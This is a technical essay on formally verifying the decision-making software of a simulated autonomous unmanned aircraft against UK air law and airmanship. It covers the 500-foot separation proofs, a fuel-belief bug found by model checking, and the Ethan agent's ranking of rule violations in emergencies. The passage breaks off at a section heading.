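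Webster, Cameron and colleagues took up this problem in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, presented at the Infotech@Aerospace conference in California in June 2012. They gave the model checker a small model of airspace with positions and speeds, and checked one rule. They published an extended account in 2014 as *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*.

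### A low-flying rule, applied to other aircraft

The rule they chose is in rule 5 of *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007*. Without written permission from the Civil Aviation Authority, an aircraft must not fly "closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure". This is a low-flying prohibition and does not mention other aircraft, but the 2012 paper treats it as a rule about separation between aircraft. The 2014 paper acknowledges that the rule concerns low flying and explicitly assumes that a safe distance between aircraft is at least 500 feet throughout a flight.

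Rule 5's 500-foot minimum does not seem to apply between aircraft, although one could argue that it does because a crewed aircraft has a person in it or because an aircraft is a kind of vehicle. Rule 8 of the same regulations lets aircraft fly in formation if their commanders have agreed to it, which would make little sense if rule 5 kept them 500 feet apart. Rule 8 also separately forbids flying so close to other aircraft "as to create a danger of collision", without specifying a distance.

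In effect, the researchers replaced a judgement about "danger of collision" with a fixed distance of 500 feet. Pilots in an agreed formation can be safe well inside that distance, while two light aircraft that meet head-on at 100 knots each close it in about a second and a half. The figure was good enough to try out the method, but the proof applies to the researchers' reading of "danger of collision", not to the wording of rule 8.

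### VEC123

The aircraft in the study existed only in a simulator. In *Certification of a Civil UAS*, Cameron, Webster and colleagues (2011) describe adding autopilot functions to an existing flight model of a light aircraft, which they gave the callsign VEC123. The simulated United Kingdom around it combined terrain from the flight simulator X-Plane with traffic from a modified air traffic control game, London Control. The aircraft's mission was to fly from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland.

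Three components control the aircraft. The Executive, again a rational agent written in Gwendolen, makes the decisions. The Planner draws up routes, and the Executive approves or rejects them. The flight control system then flies the approved route by setting headings, throttle and control surfaces. Cameron and colleagues give an example in which the quicker of two routes passes too close to another aircraft. If the Executive believes that separation is critical to safety and time is not, it picks the slower route. The researchers kept route planning out of the Executive because the calculations would have slowed its responses.

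The division also affects what a proof can cover, because the model checker AJPF examines only the Executive. In 2011 the agent itself had a belief that its direction was to the right. VEC123's Executive responds to an intruder from any direction by switching to the flight phase emergencyAvoid, and the Planner and the flight control system produce the turn. If a faulty Planner sent the aircraft left, the Executive's beliefs about its flight phase would be the same.

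### Two formulas for one rule

The 2014 paper formalizes the 500-foot rule twice. One version relies on sensor alerts, as the 2011 formulas did:

□((B(alert500) ∧ airborne) → ◇B(flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)))

The alert is a warning from the detect-and-avoid sensor that the aircraft is in danger of coming within 500 feet of another airspace user. The word "airborne" stands for five conditions in the original, which require that the agent does not believe it is waiting at the ramp, taxiing out, taxiing in, taking off or landing. The take-off and landing conditions have a legal basis, since rule 6 exempts aircraft from the 500-foot rule while they take off and land in accordance with normal aviation practice.

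Verifying this formula shows that the Executive reacts to the alert, but not that the aircraft stays 500 feet from anything. Because ◇ sets no deadline, an Executive that changed phase a minute after the intruder had gone past would satisfy the formula. The number 500 is only part of the alert's name, so renaming the alert "alert5000" would not change the result of the check. Whether the aircraft keeps its distance depends on the sensor, the Planner and the flight control system, and the researchers assume that all three work properly.

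The other version, which is the only one in the 2012 paper, is much shorter:

□¬B(separationUnsafe)

Webster and colleagues prove that the agent never holds the belief separationUnsafe, defined as the intruder being less than 500 feet away. An agent with dead sensors would normally satisfy such a formula because it would never form the belief, but here the model of the airspace calculates the true distance and supplies the belief. They write that the agent acquires the belief "only in the event that" the distance is below 500 feet. The proof shows that the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart only if the agent also acquires the belief every time the distance falls below 500 feet, which is presumably how they programmed it.

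With that in place, the formula constrains the distance itself and leaves the choice of manoeuvre open. The left-turning agent of 2011 lacked this kind of property, but neither paper tests it on the left turn.

The short formula has no exceptions. It omits the Civil Aviation Authority's written permission and all the exemptions in rule 6, such as those for police flights and gliders soaring along a hillside. More importantly, it omits the departure clause. If an aircraft passes 450 feet from one intruder because that is the only way to miss a second, the formula is false, just as it is when an aircraft passes at 50 feet through carelessness. A model that included distances could distinguish the two cases, for instance with a lower limit that applies only in an emergency. The researchers did not attempt this first step towards expressing how far a departure may go.

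### The encounter

To build the model, Webster and colleagues started from a recorded simulator flight. VEC123 is cruising straight and level when an intruder approaches head-on, and the sensor reports it at 20,000 feet. The Executive switches to emergencyAvoid and the aircraft turns right. When the sensor reports that the intruder is no longer a threat, the Executive returns to the cruise phase and the aircraft turns left to resume its route. The researchers noted the heading before the manoeuvre and after each turn, and the time between the turns.

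They then wrote a simple version of this encounter in Java, with a heading, speed, latitude and longitude for the aircraft. Both aircraft stayed at a constant altitude, as they had in the simulator. The intruder was uncooperative, meaning it flew straight and never reacted. They also cut the Executive down to the plans it needed to avoid traffic.

AJPF first checked the short formula with the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, and the formula held. This check covered a single run of the program, and the researchers concede that it could be called a test. They reply that a model checker checks every step of the run against a formal property and, if the property fails, prints the states that led to the failure. That is convenient, but logging the smallest distance in a simulator would have answered the same question.

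They then varied the sensor range. AJPF checked every value from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps, and the formula held in all 1,001 encounters. The smallest distance between the two aircraft was 1,129 feet with the longest range and 944 feet with the shortest.

Both figures are about 5.6% of the sensor range. The proportion is the same because the aircraft changes heading instantly in this version of the model, so an encounter that starts closer is a scaled-down copy of one that starts further away. Reducing the sensor range by a metre reduces separation by about six centimetres, so the gaps between the steps don't matter. This scaling also means that the 1,001 encounters provide little more information than two would. If the proportion holds at shorter ranges, separation would fall to 500 feet at a sensor range of roughly 8,900 feet, far below anything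 the researchers checked.

### 1,129 feet or 820?

In the flight simulator, the same encounter with the same 20,000-foot sensor range gave a minimum separation of 820 feet, 309 feet less than in the checker's model.

Webster and colleagues suspected the instant turns in their model, where the aircraft jumped from a heading of 0° to 10.6°. The simulated aircraft turned gradually, at 0.83 degrees per second, so the turn took about 13 seconds, during which the intruder kept approaching. When they added the turn rate to the model, the separation fell to 929 feet. They then repeated the check for all the sensor ranges, and the formula still held.

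| | Minimum separation | Margin over 500 feet | Excess over the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's model, instant turns | 1,129 ft | 629 ft | 309 ft |
| Checker's model, with turn rate | 929 ft | 429 ft | 109 ft |
| Flight simulator | 820 ft | 320 ft | – |

The 2014 paper suggests that roll rate may account for some of the remaining 109 feet. An aircraft has to bank before it turns, and the model left out the time this takes.

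Both checks of the 500-foot rule gave the same result, and the simulator's result matched, but only because there was room to spare. Cameron and colleagues had used 1,000 feet as the separation to maintain in their 2011 demonstration, a figure they called arbitrary. If that had been the legal limit, the aircraft would have met it at full sensor range in the model with instant turns but violated it in the simulator. Every step of the proof would have been correct, but the conclusion would have been wrong for the simulated aircraft.

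A shorter sensor range would cause the same problem with the 500-foot limit. A gradual turn delays the aircraft's sideways movement by the same few seconds at any range, so the shortfall of 309 feet should stay roughly constant. With a sensor range of 12,000 feet, the instant-turn model would predict about 680 feet of separation, but the simulator would show about 370, which is under the limit. These two estimates are extrapolated from the published figures and are not results from either paper.

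The improvement from 309 feet to 109 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers took the model's turn rate from the recorded flight and then compared the model with that same flight. A better test would have been to predict the separation in an encounter not used to build the model. And the 820 feet comes from a simulator, so the difference between it and a real aircraft's separation is unknown.

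### Realism against coverage

The 2014 paper argues against making the checker's model as realistic as possible, because a proof that uses a more realistic model can cover less. Suppose the sensor sends the Executive one bit, which is 1 if an intruder is approaching head-on and 0 if not. A model checker can try both values at every point in the program and so cover everything the Executive might do in response. If simulated aircraft with positions and speeds determine the bit instead, and none of them approaches head-on, the bit is never 1, and the checker never examines the part of the program that deals with intruders.

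The two versions of the 500-foot rule show this trade-off. The formula with alert500 suits a model in which alerts can arrive at any moment, so it can cover many situations, but it doesn't establish any distance. The formula with separationUnsafe establishes a distance, but only for one kind of encounter.

The researchers recommend using several models with different degrees of realism. They also propose varying other parameters besides the sensor range, such as the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, though they accept that this would take longer. Combining a hundred headings and a hundred speeds with the 1,001 sensor ranges would make just over ten million encounters. Other researchers were beginning to use an alternative approach, which is to prove properties of the geometry for all positions and speeds at once.

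The result depends on a sensor that makes no errors. Shortening its range delayed detection, but the sensor never missed the intruder or misjudged its position. Webster and colleagues had modelled missed detections in their 2011 technical report but did not combine them with distances here. The sensor was also a placeholder that reacted to any aircraft within range, whether or not it was on a collision course, so an aircraft flying a parallel course three nautical miles away would have triggered the emergency manoeuvre.

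The single intruder would also have been a harder test if it had turned left, as in the case behind the deliberate breach of 2011, because the two aircraft would have passed closer together, perhaps within 500 feet. In the 2012 encounter the lawful right turn always works, so the Executive never has a reason to break a rule.

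## 2014: twenty-three requirements and the words that call for judgement

The 500-foot experiment reappeared as part of a longer paper, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, in the May 2014 issue of the *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems*. The paper lists 23 numbered properties of VEC123's Executive, compared with three in the 2011 study.

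Seven of the 23 requirements come from the written Rules of the Air. Another fourteen are listed under airmanship, and Webster and colleagues based them on interviews with experts. The second version of the 500-foot rule and a property that exposed a programming error are the last two, and they come later in the paper. Three of the rules share one formula and another rule has three, so the numbering is slightly uneven.

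A Liverpool master's thesis by D. Liu (2012), which the 2014 paper cites, had formalized more of the Rules of the Air, putting sixty into temporal logic, but it focused on writing the formulas, not on checking an aircraft's software against them. Webster and colleagues checked a working program against their properties, assuming that its sensors were always accurate.

### One formula for three rules

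Three of the seven written rules concern collisions. Rule 10 of *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* requires each of two aircraft approaching head-on to "alter its course to the right". The other two are in Rule 8, which requires the commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision and forbids flying so close to another aircraft as to create "a danger of collision".

These are different duties. The head-on rule prescribes a manoeuvre, the second duty demands effort without naming a manoeuvre, and the third is about not getting into the situation at all. All three have the same formula in the 2014 paper:

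□(B(intruderAircraft) → ◇B(flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)))

Whenever the Executive believes that there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it is in the emergency-avoid phase.

The 2014 formula for the head-on rule no longer includes the direction of the turn, whereas the 2011 formula ended in B(direction(right)). VEC123's Executive only changes the flight phase, and Webster and colleagues assume that the Planner then calculates a route to the right and around the intruder. On that basis, they call the 2014 formula an adequate translation.

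The 2014 formula also allows any delay, because it uses ◇, whereas the 2011 formula required the agent to believe "right" at the same moment as it believed that an object was approaching. Here the paper doesn't name a component that ensures a prompt response instead. In practice, the response time depends on how soon the Executive queries its sensor and acts on the result, and no property limits that time.

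Assessing danger becomes the job of the detect-and-avoid sensor. In the paper, the belief intruderAircraft means an intruder on a collision course, so the sensor must work out which aircraft are on one before it reports anything. The simulator's placeholder sensor did not make this check.

"All possible measures" needed a different argument. Webster and colleagues reason that the aircraft's design lets the Executive respond to an intruder only by entering the emergency-avoid phase, so entering it amounts to taking every possible measure. This is valid for VEC123, but it has the odd consequence that an aircraft meets the duty more easily when its designer gives it fewer options. A human commander might slow down, call the other pilot on the radio or ask a controller for help. If the designers later let the Executive do any of these things, the old formula would no longer express the rule.

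The formula does match that duty in one respect, because neither exempts flights that air traffic control has cleared.

The ban on creating a danger of collision fits the formula worst. An aircraft breaks the ban by getting too close to another, but the formula applies only once an intruder is already there. Webster and colleagues therefore also assume that the Planner always chooses routes that avoid other aircraft. Three entries in the list of verified requirements thus rest on one result from the model checker, and the three rules differ only in their assumptions.

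### Clearance, height and weather

The taxi rule keeps its 2011 formula and gains two more:

□(B(lineUp) → B(lineUpClearanceGiven))

□(B(takeOff) → B(takeOffClearanceGiven))

The Executive must not believe that it is taxiing, lining up or taking off unless it believes that it has clearance to do so. A clearance is either given or not, so this rule needs about as little judgement as any. Part of it still depends on the Planner, which Webster and colleagues assume produces only routes for which the aircraft has clearance. In the plans that the paper prints for the end of a flight, the Executive asks for its fuel level and position, requests a taxi route from the Planner and sets off for the ramp without asking air traffic control, although the plans for taxiing out do include such a request. The formula probably does not cover taxiing at the destination, because the program treats it as a separate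 phase with its own name.

The rule on flying over towns sets a minimum of 1,000 feet above the highest nearby obstacle. Its formula is the alert version of the 500-foot rule, with alert1000 in place of alert500. The detect-and-avoid sensor raises the alert, so it would need a map of obstacles and some way to tell a "congested area" from a scattering of houses. The required response is again the emergency-avoid phase. A pilot who is too low over a town would normally climb, but the formula does not mention height. The 2014 list also omits the rule's other requirement, that the aircraft be high enough to make a safe emergency landing after a power failure.

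Both low-flying formulas exempt take-off and landing, as the law does. But *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* exempts these phases only when the aircraft follows "normal aviation practice", whereas the formulas exempt them however the aircraft flies.

Rule 7, on weather, shows more clearly how a judgement can disappear. It applies to an aircraft that cannot contact air traffic control at its destination by radio. If the destination is in a control zone (controlled airspace around an aerodrome), the aircraft must not set out when the forecasts indicate that it will arrive in visibility below 10 km or with a cloud ceiling below 1,500 feet. The forecasts that count are those which it is "reasonably practicable" for the commander to obtain. The formula is the longest of the seven:

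□((B(flightPhase(waitingAtRamp)) ∧ B(destination(D)) ∧ ¬B(location(D)) ∧ B(unableToCommunicate(D)) ∧ (B(groundVisibilityLow(D)) ∨ B(cloudCeilingLow(D))) ∧ controlZone(D)) → □B(flightPhase(waitingAtRamp)))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and D stands for the destination. If the Executive is at the ramp, has a destination, cannot contact it by radio, and believes that visibility or cloud there is "low", the Executive must stay at the ramp.

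The design deliberately replaces the numbers 10 km and 1,500 feet with the word "low". Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) explain in *Verifying autonomous systems* that an agent of this kind rarely uses exact sensor values. Another part of the system monitors the value and sends a yes-or-no alert when the value reaches a threshold, which keeps the number of cases small enough for a model checker to explore.

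"Reasonably practicable" has no such replacement. If the usual forecast service is down, a human commander could telephone the destination or ask a pilot who has just flown in from there, and the phrase governs how much of this the law expects. VEC123's environment subsystem supplies information about the weather and closed airspace. If it has no forecast, the Executive forms no belief about visibility, the "if" part of the formula is false, and the aircraft may leave. The formula gives the same result whether the subsystem checked every available source or none. Webster and colleagues assume that the sensors informing the Executive behave correctly, but a weather receiver can work correctly without seeking a forecast from other sources.

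In another respect the formula is stricter than the law. Because of the second □, an Executive that once meets the conditions must stay at the ramp forever, even if the fog lifts an hour later. Rule 7 also has an exception for a commander who obtains permission from the destination's air traffic control unit before take-off. The formula omits this ordinary written exception, although including it would have taken only one more condition.

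### Airmanship from interviews

Airmanship has no official definition to translate. Webster and colleagues call it somewhat nebulous, and they interviewed "subject matter experts" to find examples. The paper doesn't say how many experts they interviewed or what they asked, and it presents the results as a sample, not a complete list.

Half of the fourteen airmanship properties are about paying attention. The commander must pay attention to air traffic control, possible intruders, the surroundings, the fuel, the aircraft's location, the planned route and the condition of the aircraft. The formula for air traffic control is:

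□◇B(polled(atc))

The combination □◇ means "infinitely often", so at every moment in the run, there is a later moment at which the Executive believes that it has polled air traffic control.

The Executive polls VEC123's seven subsystems, checking each in turn for new information, so they cannot interrupt it. This is meant to stop a flood of messages from overwhelming the Executive, and it also reduces the number of states the checker has to explore. The Executive regularly deletes its beliefs about having polled, so one early poll is not enough to keep the formula true.

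The formula captures little of what attention means. It sets no maximum interval between polls, so an Executive that asked for instructions once a day would satisfy it. It also does not require the Executive to do anything with the answer. And it assumes a design that relies on polling. If the subsystems instead interrupted the agent as soon as something happened, the agent might never poll, and would then violate every one of these properties while being, if anything, more attentive. The checker did establish that the Executive never permanently stops polling any subsystem. This is useful to know because a program can easily get stuck waiting for one reply and ignore everything else.

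A weaker version of this property applies to the detect-and-avoid sensor. The Executive polls the sensor only while cruising or avoiding traffic, and the formula exempts the other phases. VEC123 therefore does not look for other aircraft during its approach to land, even though it is flying towards a place where aircraft gather.

Three properties cover fuel checks before taxiing, cruising and approaching. The first is:

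□(A(send(planner, enactRoute, taxi, Num)) → B(fuel(taxi, level, M)))

A(x) means that the agent does x. Here the agent, the Executive, sends the Planner a message to carry out taxi route number Num. Whenever it does so, it must believe that the fuel level is M, which can be any number, including zero. A pilot checks whether there is enough fuel, but the formula requires only that the Executive have a figure. The fuel level is compared with the needs of the flight elsewhere, when the Planner draws up a route and the Executive approves it, and none of the 23 properties covers that comparison.

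The last two airmanship properties concern diversions. A flight information service, which broadcasts advice to aircraft, might announce a smoke cloud with a radius of five nautical miles reaching up to 10,000 feet. The simpler formula, with the details of the message shortened to "notice", is:

□(B(env(fis, notice)) → ◇B(enactRoute(divert, Num)))

If the Executive believes that it has received such a notice, it will eventually believe that it has put a diversion into effect. Webster and colleagues also give a stronger version, in which the Executive must ask the Planner for a route that takes the notice into account, receive one, and then order the Planner to use it. This version rules out an agent that records a diversion without having requested a route. In both versions, the environment subsystem determines whether a notice affects the planned route, and the Planner must ensure that the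 new route avoids the smoke.

### Conduct too obvious for a rule book

Two of the airmanship properties would puzzle a flying instructor. The first is that the commander should endeavour to complete the mission until it is complete. The second is that the commander need not try to complete the mission afterwards. The formula for the second is:

□(B(missionComplete) → ◇□(¬G(completeMission) ∧ ¬I(completeMission)))

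G means that the agent has a goal, and I means that it has an intention. Once the Executive believes that the mission is complete, it must eventually drop both the goal and the intention of completing it, and never adopt either again.

People normally stop pursuing a goal once they have achieved it, so a pilot who has landed at Sumburgh and parked doesn't need to be told to stop trying to get there. In an agent program, however, a goal is an entry in a data store and stays there until an instruction removes it. While it is there, it can trigger plans, so an Executive that kept the goal might request another taxi clearance and another route. Webster and colleagues remark that such facts "cannot be considered obvious" for an autonomous system, and that somebody has to list them as requirements.

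Writing down obvious requirements also forces decisions about what they are. The property about endeavouring to complete the mission does not let the Executive abandon the goal, even after it concludes that the mission is impossible. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that it might be preferable to let the Executive give up, but they chose not to allow this. For a human pilot, turning back before it is too late is a large part of airmanship. The property also has an odd consequence when combined with the one on weather, because an Executive kept on the ramp by bad weather can satisfy both by staying there forever, provided it never gives up the goal of completing its mission.

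### The fuel reading that stayed behind

The final property on the list is even further from anything an instructor would teach:

□(B(fuel(level, L, N)) → ◇¬B(fuel(level, L, N)))

Here L is the fuel level and N is the number of the message that reported it. The Executive must eventually remove any belief about the fuel level. Otherwise it could hold an old reading and a new one at the same time, and might use the old one to approve a route for which the aircraft no longer had enough fuel.

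The researchers ran the model checker AJPF on the Executive after VEC123 had flown in the simulator. Most of the properties held, and the paper describes one of the failures in detail. AJPF returned false for the fuel property after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The researchers reran the check, recording the agent's state in detail, and found that the Executive still had a belief about 200 litres of fuel after landing at Sumburgh and returning to the ramp.

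The program received a fuel reading before taxiing out, before the approach and before taxiing in, but deleted a reading only at the last two of these points. The researchers fixed the fault by adding one instruction to one plan. They then checked the property again, and AJPF found no errors in a run that took 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds. This check took longer than the first because a checker can stop at the first violation, but has to explore every possible run to show that there is none. The two results are time-stamped less than a day apart.

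The simulated flights had not revealed the fault because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel, so it made no difference which reading the Executive used. A test would have caught the fault only if VEC123 had flown towards Sumburgh with too little fuel to land. The three fuel checks from the interviews might also have missed it, since they require the agent to have a belief about the fuel level but don't require that belief to be recent. In the formulas, the belief carries a label for the phase of flight, perhaps to guard against this, but the fuel belief in the printed record of the agent's state has none.

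This is the best evidence in the paper for the method, but it came from a property that concerns the program's housekeeping and isn't in any aviation law.

### No property for breaking a rule

Webster and colleagues knew that airmanship involves more than attention and fuel. They call breaking written rules for the sake of safety "one possible requirement" for it.

None of the 23 properties expresses such a breach. The closest are the conditions for take-off and landing, which reflect exemptions written into the law, and the diversions, in which the aircraft departs from its plan without breaking a rule.

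The 2014 list covers justified rule-breaking even less than the 2011 study, whose agent turned left when it believed that an oncoming aircraft would do the same. The 2014 formula for the head-on rule does not specify a direction, so it cannot distinguish an aircraft that obeys the rule by turning right from one that turns left for a good reason or by mistake. The list also omits the rule on left turns near an aerodrome, which conflicted with another rule in the 2011 study.

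Other properties on the list would count a justified breach as a fault. If a fuel truck caught fire beside VEC123 on the ramp, a pilot who taxied clear without waiting for permission would have a strong case under article 160 of the Air Navigation Order. An Executive that did the same would violate □(B(taxying) → B(taxiClearanceGiven)), and AJPF would report an error. None of the 2014 formulas includes the unwritten exception for such cases that Webster and colleagues described in their 2011 technical report.

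### What became of the judgement words

The 2011 report also gives a reason for simplifying the rules. They are imprecise and ambiguous, so a formula that captured their exact meaning would tend to become very large. The 2014 study kept its formulas short by replacing a judgement with a number, leaving it to another component, or dropping it.

| Wording | Treatment | What the 2014 system uses instead |
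|---|---|---|
| Flying so close as to create "a danger of collision" (rule 8) | Threshold, in the second 500-foot property | 500 feet |
| "Danger of collision" when head-on (rule 10) | Delegated | An alert from the detect-and-avoid sensor |
| "Congested area" (rule 5) | Delegated | An alert from the same sensor |
| "Pay attention" (interviews) | Delegated, apart from the polling | Each subsystem's selection of what to report |
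| A route "affected" by a closure (interviews) | Delegated | A message from the environment subsystem |
| "All possible measures" (rule 8) | Dropped | The one response that the design provides |
| "Reasonably practicable" (rule 7) | Dropped | Whatever forecasts the environment subsystem has |
| "Normal aviation practice" (rule 6) | Dropped | The name of the flight phase |

A threshold is at least easy to dispute. Anyone who thinks 500 feet is too little can argue for another figure, as other researchers did at length when they defined "well clear" numerically.

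Delegation is normal engineering, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend it as a division of labour. One analysis establishes that the agent makes correct choices given its beliefs, and another establishes how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. This works well for a quantity like altitude, where a sensor's reading can be compared with a true value. But somebody has to decide what counts as "danger" before anyone can measure how accurately a sensor detects it. The 2014 paper leaves that decision to the sensor's designers without specifying what they should do.

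Dropping a phrase weakens the evidence most, because the model checker's result looks the same with or without it. The verified formula for rule 7 omits the commander's duty to look for a forecast, and a reader would have to go back to the regulations to notice the omission.

The formalization preserved the meaning of "endeavour" better than the meanings of the other words. Ordinary temporal logic can express that a mission ends in success, but not that someone is trying to complete it. The logic for rational agents can express trying with the operator G, so the formula can require the Executive to keep the goal without requiring it to succeed.

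Webster and colleagues did not formalize the phrase "as soon as it is possible to do so" in rule 14, which says when an aircraft must leave the landing area after landing. The temporal operator "eventually" is too weak to express this, and "always" is irrelevant. They suggest a model checker that can handle real time, with formulas such as ◇≤5s x, which means that x becomes true within five seconds. That would be another threshold, and five seconds might be longer than necessary on an empty runway but impossible behind a queue of taxiing aircraft.

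Lawmakers could in principle reword the rules of the air for software. In Britain, however, the *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026), from a law reform project on autonomous flight, concluded that the current rules are adequate in the short term.

### The case for partial evidence

The researchers did not think that verifying 23 properties would get an aircraft certified. In their tutorial slides *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis call this kind of verification "clearly not sufficient" for certification and add that there is more to being a pilot than following the Rules of the Air. They also say it is impossible to verify that an agent is equivalent to a pilot. They argue that verification supplies something that certification otherwise lacks.

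Part of that case is a comparison with human pilots. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that a safety argument usually takes a pilot's good intentions for granted. With a rational agent, one can check in every possible run whether it ever chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe. Patchett and colleagues add that test pilots are highly trained and may not make the same decisions as ordinary pilots, whereas a checker can examine the same software that will make the decisions in service.

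This argument is sound for decisions that the agent itself makes. It is weaker for the collision rules, because VEC123's Executive decides so little about them. The 2014 paper claims to have shown equivalence to a human pilot "even to a limited extent", and that extent is therefore very limited. The following year, Patchett and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2014 paper, wrote more cautiously that the software's decisions match the pilot's "at a basic level".

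Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the model checker, AJPF, would also have to go through a formal qualification process before the FAA or the Civil Aviation Authority could accept its results.

Patchett and colleagues doubted that any unmanned aircraft would ever be certified on virtual evidence alone, but they still saw value in the work because it shows a test team where to concentrate. The 2014 paper helps with this by noting the researchers' assumptions for nearly every property. The notes on the collision rules suggest testing in flight whether the sensor reports every aircraft on a collision course and whether the Planner's route turns the aircraft to the right.

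## 2013 to 2021: choosing which rule to break in an emergency

The programs in the earlier studies broke a rule only where their designers had foreseen the need and added a plan or an exception, as Webster and colleagues did in 2011 for the left turn. In an unforeseen emergency, such an agent would have no plan. For instance, no property of VEC123 covered what it should do if its only response to an intruder failed.

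In 2013, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proposed in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that a planner suggest several courses of action and label each with the rules and principles it risks violating. The agent compares the labels and carries out the least bad plan. This method doesn't need a list of the occasions for breaking a rule, but someone has to rank the rules and principles by how serious it is to break them.

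The paper belongs to machine ethics, the study of programs that follow ethical principles, but its motive is certification. Dennis and colleagues point out that people assume a human pilot will disregard the Rules of the Air to save a life. Nobody can assume this of a program, so they wanted to build justified rule-breaking into the software in a form that a model checker could examine.

### Ranking the violations

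The researchers extended Gwendolen, the language of the earlier agents, into a prototype called Ethan. An Ethan agent has a list of "ethical concerns", which are things it should avoid doing. Each is written E(c, φ, i), meaning that in context c the outcome φ is a violation of rank i, where a higher rank is worse. The context is the phase of flight, which matters because moving ten metres left might injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but is usually harmless in the air.

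The paper ranks breaches of the Rules of the Air in the same list as physical harm. In its airborne example, breaking the turn-right rule has rank 2 and colliding with another aircraft has rank 4, which is worse. The agent therefore breaks the law if every alternative is worse.

To compare two plans, let S₁ be the set of concerns that plan p₁ violates and S₂ the set that plan p₂ violates. Then p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if either of these conditions holds:

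1. S₂ contains a concern that outranks every concern in S₁.
2. At some rank i, S₁ contains fewer concerns than S₂, and the two sets match one for one at every rank above i.

If neither plan beats the other, they are equally ethical. (The printed version of condition 1 has S₂ in both places, so nothing could satisfy it, but condition 2 covers the same cases.)

The agent compares the worst violations first and moves down the ranks only to break a tie, as in alphabetical ordering. No number of lesser violations can outweigh a greater one, so the agent prefers a plan that breaks six rank-2 rules to one that risks a single rank-3 collision, however small the risk. Dennis and colleagues also chose to count only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly, so flying 450 feet above a house and flying 50 feet above it are the same violation of the 500-foot rule.

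### The intruder that keeps coming

The researchers based their scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the airborne scenario, an unmanned aircraft is cruising when an intruder approaches head-on. The agent first follows its ordinary plans, which the researchers assume are already verified against the Rules of the Air. It turns right and waits. The intruder, whose pilot may be malicious or just badly trained, does not move out of the way.

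Ethan does not let an agent use the same plan twice for the same goal, and turning right was the only lawful plan it had. It therefore asks the planner for alternatives and gets three:

| Plan | What it risks violating | Ranks, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The turn-right rule (φ₁) | 2 |
| Return to base | Avoiding collisions with aircraft (φ₄) | 4 |
| Emergency landing | Avoiding collisions with aircraft (φ₄), avoiding collisions with objects on the ground (φ₃), the 500-foot rule (φ₂) | 4, 3, 2 |

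Every option breaks a rule. The agent first turns left because that is the least serious violation, at rank 2, but the intruder matches the turn. The two remaining plans tie at rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3, where the emergency landing is worse because it risks hitting something on the ground. The agent therefore returns to base and escapes the intruder.

In this example, the 500-foot rule sets a minimum height, which is closer to its legal meaning than the separation distance used in the 2012 study. It has the same rank as the turn-right rule, so the ordering would not have favoured a plan that broke only one of them over a plan that broke only the other.

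In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. It can land in a field with power lines, in a field with people, or on an empty road. It picks the road. Landing on the road or in the field with power lines would put critical infrastructure at risk, but that field also has objects to hit, and hitting people is worse than either.

### What AJPF proved

The model checker AJPF had no way to express "the best available plan". Dennis and colleagues therefore made Ethan record, as beliefs, which plans it could use, which it had already tried and what each would violate. From these the agent deduces othersViolate(L), which is true if every untried plan violates at least one concern in the list L. The belief concern(φ) means that the plan it has selected violates φ. They checked four formulas for the intruder scenario, one per concern. The first and last were:

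□(B(concern(φ₁)) → B(othersViolate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄])))

□(B(concern(φ₄)) → B(othersViolate([φ₄])))

The first formula allows the agent to break the turn-right rule only if it believes every other untried plan would break a rule or risk a collision. The last formula allows it to risk hitting an aircraft only if it believes every other untried plan carries the same risk.

In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so AJPF explored every combination of the three plans succeeding and failing. All four formulas held. Each check covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer. The checks excluded the planner, because the researchers had written its suggestions into the program by hand for each scenario. They left open how well the method would scale.

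Dennis and Fisher's later survey of such systems, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), summarizes the result as showing that the agent violated a principle "only because all the other available options were worse". The published formulas prove the slightly weaker claim that the other options were at least as bad when each option is judged by its worst violation. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent wrongly chooses the emergency landing, which violates φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄, over the return to base. All four formulas would still be true, because the return to base, the only untried alternative, violates φ₄, which is on the list in every relevant formula. The formulas would therefore catch an agent that skipped the left turn, but not one that made the wrong second choice. Dennis and colleagues mention that further formulas of the same kind could establish that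 the agent always takes the best option.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) is the team's fuller journal account. In its emergency-landing check, the aircraft could also have an empty field available, and landing there violates nothing. AJPF tried all fifteen combinations of one or more of the four landing sites. The properties named the outcomes directly, for instance that the aircraft should land on a public road only if no empty field is available.

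### Necessity

The first formula above comes close to the necessity condition that the 2011 formulas left out. An Ethan agent that turned left before trying every lawful and safe plan would violate this formula. The belief othersViolate has the same role as a proposition such as noLawfulEscape, and the planner's labels determine when othersViolate is true.

Ethan is stricter than the law in one respect, because it breaks a rule only after its lawful plans have failed or when none apply. Article 160 of the Air Navigation Order does not require a pilot to try the lawful manoeuvre first. If an oncoming aircraft dropped its left wing, as in the 2011 example, a human pilot could see that turning right was a bad idea before doing it. An Ethan agent with a lawful plan for turning right would turn into the other aircraft's path and consider turning left only after that had failed.

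The ordering also captures a little of the requirement to limit a departure from the rules. Between two otherwise equal plans, the agent chooses the one that breaks fewer rules. But it does not minimize how far or for how long it breaks a rule, because the ordering does not represent degrees of violation. There is no duty to report, although Ethan's stored beliefs about tried plans and violated concerns contain most of what the British written report would need.

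### Missing options and wrong labels

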